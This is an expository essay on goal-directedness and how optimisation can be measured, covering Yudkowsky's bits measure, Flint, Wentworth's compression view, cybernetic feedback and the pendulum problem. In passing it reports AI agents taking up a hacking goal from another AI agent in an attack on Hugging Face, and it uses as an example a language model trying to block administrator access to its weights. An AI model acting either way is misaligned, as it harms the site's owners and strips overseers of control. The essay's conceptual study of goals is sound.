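# Goal-directedness and optimisation processes: what they are, and when a goal may be ascribed to a system

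## The question and the cases used to test answers

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is organised towards some outcome. People say that a thermostat tries to keep the room at 20 degrees, that a bacterium looks for sugar, and that a chess program wants the other side's queen. Some of these descriptions are figures of speech and some seem to be literally true, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which are which. To ascribe a goal to a system is to claim that it has that particular goal, whether or not it has a mind. The question is what justifies such a claim and what it lets people predict.

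Identifying an artificial agent's goal is of practical use because it helps predict what the agent will do next. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. An agent that booked a 4 a.m. flight to get the lowest fare will do so again next month, whereas one that misread the date may well not. Levine accepts the old objection that software has no goals, only users who do, for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. He cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent and not from any human. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues,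 2026) points out that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

Knowing a system's goal can let someone predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A person playing against a strong chess program cannot say which move it will make next (if she could, she would play as well as it does), but she can say with some confidence that she will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, generalises this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If he thinks a mind is powerful and he knows something about its preferences, he predicts that it will steer events towards outcomes that rank higher in those preferences. With billiard balls, by contrast, one has to follow the collisions to know where the balls will come to rest.

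Whether a system is intelligent is a poor first question, because the word "intelligent" brings in understanding, consciousness and likeness to humans, which people can argue about for a long time. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether anyone is justified in attributing even beliefs to AI systems. We can worry about what a system will bring about without settling that debate. A program that only computes can still empty a bank account. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without thinking, which is part of why Yudkowsky speaks of optimisation processes and not just of minds. Intelligence can also be present where a goal seems to be missing. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint counts a neural network that identifies faces in photographs as an AI system, but not as a system that moves anything towards a target.

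### The vocabulary

The standard example in this literature is a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese, and it is enough to illustrate most of the terms.

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. If the maze is a grid and only the mouse's position changes, the state is the square the mouse is on. An *outcome* is the result of a course of events. Usually that is the last state (the mouse is at the cheese), but it can be the whole route if it matters how the mouse got there.

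A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. The mouse's ordering might put nothing lowest, then a crumb, then the whole cheese. An observer ascribes the ordering, and the mouse need not compare anything. An observer can also write down an ordering for a thermostat, ranking a room at 20 degrees above a room at 17.

Ranks are enough as long as every action has one certain result. Suppose, though, that the left-hand corridor leads to a crumb for sure, while the right-hand corridor leads to the whole cheese half the time and to nothing the other half. The ranking does not tell the mouse which way to go. A *utility function* does, because it gives each outcome a number, and numbers have averages. The average for an action $a$, its expected utility, is

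$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

that is, the utility of each outcome $o$ multiplied by its probability given the action, and then the sum. Let nothing be worth 0 and the whole cheese 10. The right-hand corridor then averages 5. If the crumb is worth 2, the mouse should go right; if it is worth 8, it should go left. Both sets of numbers agree with the same ranking, so the ranking alone could not have decided the matter. The scale itself is arbitrary (doubling all the numbers, or adding 100 to each, changes no choice). What counts is how far up the crumb lies between nothing and the cheese.

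A *policy* is a rule that says which action a system takes, or with what probability, in each situation. "Turn left at every junction" is a policy. Arghal and colleagues, who had a language model navigate a grid by moving up, down, left or right, write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A policy need not mention a goal. *Goal-Directedness*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a simple program that learns from reward. Such a program may learn a direct map from states to actions, and following that map may repeatedly bring its surroundings to a certain state, even though the program does not explicitly represent that state as a goal.

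The *agent* is whatever selects the actions, and the *environment* is everything else that affects their results. The mouse is the agent and the maze is its environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the mouse alongside a language model on a server, with the possible goal of blocking administrator access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. There the model is the agent and the server is the environment. The boundary between agent and environment is not always clear. In Flint's example of a robot moving a vase, we can identify the robot as the part that does the work. A tree likewise grows towards its full size, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is doing this and which part is undergoing it.

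### Any goal, which goal, how competent

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win, a strong player losing on purpose to please a child, or a toddler who likes pushing the pieces about and has no goal in the game. The results are the same in each case, but the players differ in how competent they are, which goal they have, and whether they have any goal in the game. People regularly take evidence about one of these three things as evidence about another.

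The most common mistake is to infer from a system's failure that it has no goal. Arghal and colleagues warn against this when testing AI agents, because consistent failure may only show that the task is beyond the agent. False beliefs can also mislead an observer about a system's goal. Levine's pizza drone has a harmless goal, but if its map marks a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, and an onlooker could easily conclude that it intended to put the pizza there.

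The environment can also hide a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the mouse in a maze from which someone has removed the cheese. No route is now better than any other, so comparing the mouse's route with the best one can't distinguish a mouse hunting hard for cheese from one wandering at random. Even when the cheese is there and the mouse goes straight to it, we may not know whether it is after this piece or any piece, or whether it would still run if it could only eat the cheese later. In Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis example, a player's goal might be to win the match, to win it by some margin, or to win it within a certain number of minutes. We may be quite sure that the player has a goal of this kind and still be unable to tell which.

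### The test cases

Writers on the subject test their definitions on a small stock of examples. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists about twenty, including a plant, a rocket's targeting system and an agent that always twitches. Eight cases are enough to show where definitions tend to go wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone, which they call the cheese-craving stone. The stone cannot move, so nothing it does falls short of the best it could do. A test that only compares behaviour with the best available behaviour therefore cannot exclude the stone, even though a stone lacks a goal if anything does.

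A ball released on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom, even if somebody knocks it aside on the way. Almost everyone would say that gravity pulls the ball there, not that the ball wants to be there. But when Flint moves his sleeping dog a few inches, and the dog wakes and still finds its water bowl, most people would say that the dog was after water, in large part because it got back on course after a disturbance. According to *Defining optimization*, most attempts at a definition include systems like the ball, although people are mainly interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

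The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits the idea to Abram Demski. A cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. So if a system optimises something whenever there is much more of that thing than there would be without the system, the cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. Filan's view, and surely the common one, is that the cap is a rigid object and that the aim belonged to whoever designed it.

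People are less sure about the thermostat. It registers the temperature, can turn the heating on or off, and makes up for the lost heat when someone opens a window. But it may contain little more than a strip of metal that bends, and somebody else set the dial. Levine is willing to say that a thermostat pursues a temperature, and he places it low on a scale of agency, below chess engines.

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a stronger candidate for having a goal, since nobody set a dial for it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes the goal-directedness of simple organisms as a bias towards keeping themselves going, rather than a program from outside or a purpose in a mind, and contrasts it with a machine whose designer assigned the goal. But a reader of Filan's essay objected that the bubbles in a pan of boiling water also move along a gradient, grow, split and vanish, and that bacteria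 look like agents only because people know less about how they work. Someone in the same discussion disagreed, replying that one can understand an optimisation algorithm completely and still recognise it as one. That reply seems right, but it gives no way to distinguish the bacterium from the bubble.

Natural selection has no body, senses or plan. People still say that evolution "designed" the eye, but they withdraw the word when challenged. *Optimisation*, an essay on selection and prediction, partly explains their discomfort by distinguishing two reasons a thing may be good at achieving an outcome. Either predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide its behaviour, or a process of selection has favoured behaviour that achieves it. Bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic are an example of the second. Natural selection makes no predictions, and talk of goals comes most naturally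 where there is prediction.

It is easy to ascribe a goal to the chess program, because it plans many moves ahead and anyone who plays against it will treat it as trying to win. The remaining doubt, as with the thermostat's dial, is that the goal may really be the programmer's.

A language-model agent is a program trained on a very large amount of text and then connected to tools, so that it can browse, write files and run code as well as answer questions. Intuition is least steady about this case. The agent is the only one of the eight that can state a goal in plain English, but it learned English from people who had goals, and might produce the same sentence without having one. If it does have a goal, the goal may be what the user typed or something left over from training.

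### What an account has to do

An account of goal-directedness should cover systems without minds. Otherwise it would not apply to the bacterium or natural selection, and we could not apply it to AI agents until the dispute about machine minds was settled. It should also exclude the stone. This takes some care, because one can always name an outcome that the stone achieves perfectly, such as staying where it is, and an account that accepts such outcomes implies that everything has goals.

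Finally, it should support predictions about new situations. A complete list of the turns the mouse took on Monday describes that day perfectly but doesn't help predict the mouse's path on Tuesday, when the cheese is in another corner. The hypothesis that the mouse is after cheese may get a few of Monday's turns wrong, but it lets us predict that the mouse will head for the new corner on Tuesday.

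It is hard to meet the first two demands together without making arbitrary choices. An account broad enough to include natural selection tends to include the ball too, and sometimes the bottle cap. Requiring planning excludes the ball and the cap, but also natural selection and the bacterium. The demand for predictions does not settle which cases to include, because the ball is at least as predictable as the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that researchers instead measure how well a formal model fits the system they apply it to. Any account of goal-directedness has to address this conclusion, though it may be too pessimistic.

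There are five competing accounts. On Yudkowsky's, a process optimises to the extent that it hits a small target, meaning that its outcome ranks high in its preference ordering and few possible outcomes rank as high. Flint defines optimisation by a system's tendency to reach the same small set of states from many starting points and despite disturbances. A third account draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. On this account, a system has a goal when ascribing that goal is the best way to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal measure from this idea. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that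 score high on an objective represented within it. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* adopts this definition. The fifth account treats goal-directedness as a cluster of features that tend to occur together, such as planning, persistence and adapting to change. None of these features is strictly necessary or sufficient, and the cluster has no sharp boundary.

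## Optimisation as hitting a small target

A Toyota Corolla contains about $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a car. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a car with a broken air conditioner. Yudkowsky uses this example in his essay *Optimization* (2008), alongside the winning moves in a game of chess. In both cases, very few of the possible outcomes are as good as the actual one for someone who wants to drive or to win. The smaller the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, the more powerful the process that produced the actual one.

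The Corolla is optimised because its designers had to hit a tiny target to make a working car at all. It does not have to be optimal to count as optimised, and some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer.

### The measure

Putting a number on this takes a preference ordering and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. If the outcomes are finite in number, one can count them. Count those at least as good as the outcome achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

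$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

The result is the optimisation power in bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, and 20 bits means a target of about one in a million. We take the logarithm because the fractions quickly become too small to handle. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the example of reordering the letters of a book at random until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts.

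A panel of ten two-way switches that controls the lights in a theatre has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings. The director thinks four of them light the scene perfectly and ranks all the others lower. If a technician leaves the panel in one of those four, the share of settings at least as good is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The worst setting would score 0, since every setting is at least as good.

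Counting treats all 1,024 settings as equally likely when nobody is optimising. But suppose the switches are worn, and when nobody touches the panel it drops into one of the director's four settings half the time. An equally good result now had a probability of 1/2 anyway, and the score is 1 bit. The ordering and the outcome are the same as before, so the whole difference of 7 bits comes from the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore writes the measure with a default probability $p(y)$ for each outcome $y$, meaning its probability if the agent does nothing or takes some default action:

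$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. Without such probabilities, one can make the score as high as one likes. A reader of the same post imagines a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in the first and break in a different way in each of a huge number of others. If the ordering puts the first on top, merely counting outcomes gives a very high score to anything that happens. Giving each outcome with broken laws a default probability of nearly zero removes the problem.

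The baseline also determines what the account implies about the stone, the ball and the bottle cap. Suppose the top-ranked outcome is that the stone stays where it is. A baseline that counts all the places where the stone might be gives it a high score, but a realistic baseline gives it about 0 bits, because a stone left alone is nearly certain to stay put. The ball in the valley also scores about 0 bits if the baseline includes gravity. The bottle cap is harder to exclude. If water has one chance in a thousand of lasting a year in an open bottle, the cap scores about 10 bits. Yudkowsky could reply that the cap, like the Corolla, is an optimised object and that the bits belong to its designer, but the formula doesn't assign them to either the cap or the designer.

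It is not obvious where the baseline should come from. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objects that learning more about how an agent works seems to make its results less optimised, since they are then less surprising. One reply imagines a robot tidying a room that would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without it, so the robot scores 11 bits. Knowing in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't change the score, because the comparison is with a room that has no robot in it. The comparison can also be tested by running the experiment with and without the robot. I think this is a good answer for robots, which we can take out of the room, but a weaker one for natural selection, where nobody knows what to remove.

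*Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a reader's comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), argues that measuring optimisation against a baseline is a way to check agents we have already found, not a way to find them. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to an airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, though not which turns the friend will take. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. To construct it, we have to ignore that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else we know about the city and the car, which requires having already identified the friend as the agent.

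### Processes first, intelligence afterwards

Yudkowsky speaks of processes partly because of natural selection, and partly because the source of an achievement may have no clear boundary. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that the same person could build a much better car today than in the early 1900s, and could build little more than a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, replying that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of people, although much of the effort comes at the end.

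An improbably good result is evidence of an optimisation process but not necessarily of a mind, because natural selection can also produce one. When Yudkowsky explains the measure to popular audiences, someone usually asks whether this is the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agrees that it would not, but the creationists leave out natural selection, which accumulates complexity over billions of years by non-randomly keeping some chance mutations and discarding others. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he also objects to lumping natural selection and intelligence together. He calls them almost absolutely different in a number of important ways, even though some of the same concepts describe both.

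Yudkowsky then defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. "Across domains" distinguishes people from a program that only plays chess. Efficiency is optimisation power, in bits, divided by the resources used or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system. A senior AI researcher once suggested to him that an AI system's intelligence might be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objects that these are resources the system uses, so they belong in the divisor. By his standard evolution is stupid, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly, because human engineers use vastly less time and material than a planet full of evolving species.

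The concept of optimisation therefore comes before that of intelligence, and nothing in the measure refers to thought or understanding.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, which let people achieve unlikely things too. Dividing by resources also helps answer this, because a rich person who gets a house built has spent a lot per bit. But a commenter on a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, argued that the division makes sense only for intermediate goals, since something is a resource only if one could have spent it on another goal. Petrol counts as a resource in driving to work because the driver could have used it to visit her sister. If the ordering covers everything she wants, it already ranks the outcome with petrol left over above the one without, so dividing by petrol would count it twice.

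### Effort, luck and unknown preferences

Because the measure depends only on the outcome, it ignores effort. Someone who tries all 1,024 switch settings gets the same 8 bits as an expert who gets the lighting right on the second attempt. A reader of *Optimization* observed that if neither time nor the number of trials matters, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky again answers by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, which gives a measure of intelligence but doesn't change the measure of power.

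A related objection is that the measure ignores the shape of the problem. Finding the highest peak in a mountain range seems to need a better optimiser than finding the top of a single hill, but the scores are equal if both targets occupy the same fraction of the map. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching. Solutions that lie close together for a human engineer may lie far apart for natural selection, which has to move from one strand of DNA to another. A mind much better than ours might find chess as trivial as water running downhill, because it could see at once how to write a short program that plays it. He thinks this also explains why people find machines unimpressive. They give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to a human, even if a snail would find them hard, and they count a chess program as one achievement by its programmers, although the program has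 to find good moves afresh in each game.

I think he is right to separate power from effort. But this means that two systems with the same score on one task may differ enormously in what they could do elsewhere, so we can predict little about their performance on other tasks from that score.

The objection about evidence is more serious. Yudkowsky reads the score as the degree of surprise one should feel at the outcome if no optimisation were going on, and he infers that highly optimised events are strong evidence of optimisation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares this to a common mistake with p-values in statistics. The formula adds up the probabilities of all outcomes as good as the actual one or better (the "tail" of the distribution), whereas a sound inference compares how probable the actual outcome is on each hypothesis:

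$$\frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{optimiser})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no optimiser})}$$

A result can be unlikely to arise by chance and still be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits of optimisation, and we observe a result worth 10. Chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 times, but the result is still evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better. Similarly, a chess player who picks legal moves at random will occasionally take a queen before losing. That is an unusually good game for a random player, but it should still convince us that we are not watching a strong chess program.

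The commenter grants that the inference works if, assuming there is an optimiser, it is equally likely to exert any number of bits of optimisation. We rarely have reason to believe that. To infer from a system's results whether it is pursuing a goal, we usually need some idea of how competent it would be at pursuing that goal.

The measure can also mistake luck for optimisation. Someone who buys a ticket and wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million has achieved an outcome that scores about 24 bits. For such cases, Yudkowsky has a version that rates the plan by the share of all possible plans with at least as high an expected utility. This requires a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes. Buying the ticket then scores poorly, since most other uses of the money have a higher expected utility. The score also depends on whose probabilities we use. If the agent knows more than the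 observer, the observer will underrate its plans, and the agent will keep doing better on average than the observer expected.

All of this assumes that we know the preference ordering. If someone flips a coin 30 times, we can always describe the result as 30 bits of optimisation by a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Robin Hanson raised the general worry that any behaviour optimises some preferences or other. Yudkowsky replied that ascribing preferences has to shorten the description of what happens, including what happens later. A process whose preferences run in a circle has no ordering, and he does not count its cycling as optimisation. But he thinks we can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing its final aim. If we found alien machinery in space with flexible superconducting cables, we could see that the cables were an excellent way of moving electricity, and infer that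 some powerful process had produced them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Measures that use utilities

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which often matters. Coming second out of three seems a greater achievement if second place is nearly as good as first than if it is barely better than last, but the formula gives both cases the same score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this. It follows the example of Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague notion into a quantity measured in bits, in the hope that something similar might be possible for optimisation.

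The proposed repair replaces the share of default probability with a share of default expected utility, where the utility of every outcome is measured from the worst one. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. The worst contributes nothing to the total, so the outcomes at least as good as the second-best make up all of it, and the second-best scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 if it were worth 1 instead of 9, so the formula fails on the case that motivated it. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth −1,000 and cannot happen raises the second-best's score to about 0.58 bits, although an impossible outcome should not affect the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes this distortion as lowering the score, but on its own formula the score rises, towards the one that Yudkowsky's measure gives.

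*Optimisation Measures* starts from conditions that a good measure should meet, then checks which measures meet them. The score now depends on the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that results from an action $a$, and the utility function $u$. The table lists the six formal conditions and shows how Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes of the action, and a newer proposal by Scott Garrabrant fare on each.

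| Condition | What it requires | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | No | Yes |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility as it was scores 0 | No | Yes |
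| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores | Yes | No |

Under Yudkowsky's measure, the action with the highest expected utility can get the lowest score. Suppose three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely if an agent does nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of about 2.3 and scores 0.72 bits on average. Guaranteeing the middle outcome raises the expected utility to 3 but scores only 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes lowers the expected utility to 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

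One measure does meet all six conditions, and the trouble is that it is too familiar. Convex-linearity implies that the score of an action is the average of scores attached to single outcomes. Strict monotonicity implies that these averages put actions in the same order as expected utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the scores of the outcomes must then be the original utilities with a different zero and a different unit. Requiring a score of 0 for unchanged expected utility fixes the zero. A typical result is

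$$OP = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are any two fixed outcomes, the first better than the second. For the mouse in the maze this could be its gain in expected utility, with the gap between the whole cheese and nothing as the unit.

The conflict is with a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The measure should lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, as Shannon's measure did for probability. A rescaled expected utility does not. The six formal conditions are therefore consistent with one another, and the "impossibility result" of the title is weaker than its name suggests. *Optimisation Measures* allows that a cleverer choice of unit might still yield an interesting measure, but calls the theorem moderately strong evidence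 against this.

Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity. It starts from the amount by which an action disturbs the world, whatever anyone wants, and defines optimisation as the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good:

$$OP^{+} = \min_{p' :\, \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under this definition, an agent that ransacks the house to find its keys gets credit only for the disturbance that finding them required. A second term covers actions that make things worse. Oddly, if a room has an even chance of being tidy, raising that chance to three-quarters scores about 0.2 bits, but raising it to certainty scores infinity.

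Perhaps the measure should not involve utilities. Alex Altair has argued that optimisation concerns only orderings. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the argument for this view is that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, whereas natural selection just generates mutations, some of which die out. If that is right, the failures in the table matter much less, since three of the six conditions applied there to Yudkowsky's measure concern expected utility or the size of utilities. But orderings have a drawback when a process goes on for a long time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks cannot be averaged over a series of moments, so one can only pick out something like the median moment, which is an arbitrary choice.

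### Optimisation as compression

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) connects optimisation to information theory by a different route in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions and rare things long ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model assigns outcome $x$ the probability $q(x)$, the best code for that model describes $x$ in $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits. If the model assigns a high probability to there being a house on a certain plot, its code has a short description for the plot with a house and a long one for the plot with piles of timber. Builders who turn the timber into a house therefore shorten the description of the world in that code. Wentworth defines optimisation as this kind of shortening.

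Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a code. Let

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{u(y)},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of $x$ then has length $-\log_2 q(x) = \log_2 Z - u(x)$, and the average length is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(X)] = \log_2 Z - \mathbb{E}[u(X)].$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the agent's actions, minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility. The average length equals $H(p_a) + D_{KL}(p_a \,\|\, q)$, where the entropy $H(p_a)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is and the divergence measures how far the world departs from the model. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore be described as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model of it.

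The equivalence is exact, but it does not supply the missing measure of power, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows. The number of bits that one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities. In the mouse's maze, where a crumb is worth 2 and the whole cheese 10, getting the cheese instead of the crumb saves 8 bits. Doubling all the utilities raises this to 16 bits without changing the mouse's choices.

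The old objection that this kind of measure ignores effort applies here too. A commenter imagines a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks along the bottom row and another wants them along the top. Both wishes shrink the set of possible arrangements by the same amount, but the second takes much more work. Wentworth replied that lifting the rocks uses energy that could have been used for something else, so the extra work is counted once the description covers the rest of the world as well as the wall. This reply is reasonable in principle, but it makes the bits very hard to count, since one would need a code for everything else the energy might have done.

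In Wentworth's account, neither of the two models has to be inside the system. The model $p_a$ belongs to an observer, $q$ describes what the world is moving towards, and there need not be a separate optimiser. The account can therefore apply to natural selection as readily as to the builders, but it gives no reason to think that either contains a representation of the outcome.

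## Goals as reaching a target despite disturbance

A measure based only on outcomes gives the same score to an unguided torpedo that happens to hit a moving ship and to one that steers towards the ship and hits it. But if the ship had turned, the unguided torpedo would have missed, while the guided one would have turned too. On another group of accounts, which build on this difference, a system is goal-directed if it tends to reach a certain state even when something disturbs it.

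### Negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the gap between the current state and a target. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, grew largely out of the short article that followed.

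Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. They admit that this is vague, and make it more precise by appealing to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

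A simple version of the mechanism fits in one line. Let $g$ be the target temperature of a room and $x_t$ its temperature at step $t$, and let a heating and cooling system correct a fixed fraction $k$ of the error at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t - g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{t+1} - g = (1-k)(x_t - g).$$

With $k = 0.5$, a room that is 4 degrees too cold is 2 degrees too cold at the next step and then 1. With $k = 2.5$, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so the room goes from 4 degrees too cold to 6 too warm to 9 too cold. The second system also responds to its error at every step, but it never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way and misses its target. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

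The article treats only some machines as purposeful. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands move towards no final condition, and a gun can fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is purposeful in itself. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is too quick for any signal from the frog to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, but they reserve "teleological" for behaviour that feedback guides along the way.

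Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation at the time, chiefly because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Feedback removes this difficulty, because the torpedo turns in response to the signal it is receiving now, not because of the future collision. The same description applies to machines and animals, whatever they are made of.

### Persistence and plasticity

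Feedback may not be the only way to stay on course, so in the 1950s and early 1960s Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe the pattern of behaviour itself. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their approach with two definitions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it finds prey wherever in the field it starts, and persistent because it changes course when the prey does.

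Neither definition mentions wanting, intending or purpose, so an account of goals built on them is not circular. Such an account also makes goal-directedness a fact about how the system works now. A designer's intentions are not necessary, because a suitable machine might come about by accident, nor are they sufficient, because a weapon can be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. For the same reason, whether the thermostat is goal-directed does not depend on who set its dial.

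Mammals, for example, regulate the water in their blood. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, which keeps the concentration of water near 90 per cent.

### The pendulum

A pendulum that is pushed eventually comes to rest at the bottom of its arc. It is plastic, because it gets there from either side, and persistent, because it returns there after gusts of wind, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and argues that no refinement of the account solves it.

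Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. The variables of a simple pendulum are not independent. If the bob has mass $m$ and hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the force pulling it back along its arc is $mg\sin\theta$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so the displacement determines the restoring force. When an animal regulates its blood, however, no law of physics ties how much it drinks to how fast its kidneys work.

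Bedau replies that modified pendulums can meet these conditions. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, the bob can hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. If the system needs two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob above a magnet has them. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

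Requiring instead that the disturbance be independent of the correction would exclude nearly every system Nagel meant to include, because the correction matches the disturbance in any system that works properly. He therefore added that the match must come from how the system is put together, and not from laws of nature alone. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answers that a marble in a bowl behaves the same way. The marble no longer rolls back to the middle if the bowl is smashed, so its return also depends on how the system is put together.

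Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the middle is of no value to anything. Suppose an animal kept its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object would move exactly as the marble does, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because the animal benefits. Bedau means benefit literally. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off, but not for the whirlpool in an emptying bath, even though the whirlpool would vanish without it.

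This separates the animal from the pendulum, but it is less convincing for machines. A torpedo left over from a war might home in on an empty hulk, correcting its course along the way, when nobody alive cares whether it hits. Ascribing a goal to it would still help someone who needed to get out of its way. Value may help explain why systems with goals exist, since people and natural selection tend to keep what is useful to something, but it adds little when predicting what such a system will do.

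### The missing mouse

Israel Scheffler argued against Braithwaite with the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but no chain of events leads from its crouching to a caught mouse, so there is nothing for it to reach by different paths. A torpedo that always overshoots because its feedback is badly damped raises the same difficulty, since a system that always fails has no goal if only success reveals one.

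The natural repair is to say that the cat was after a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have caught it, adjusting its behaviour as necessary. Sommerhoff had already put his definitions in this counterfactual form, and Tugby thinks it is the best hope for anyone who wants to reduce goals to behaviour. He then draws on a parallel debate about properties such as fragility to show why it fails as a definition.

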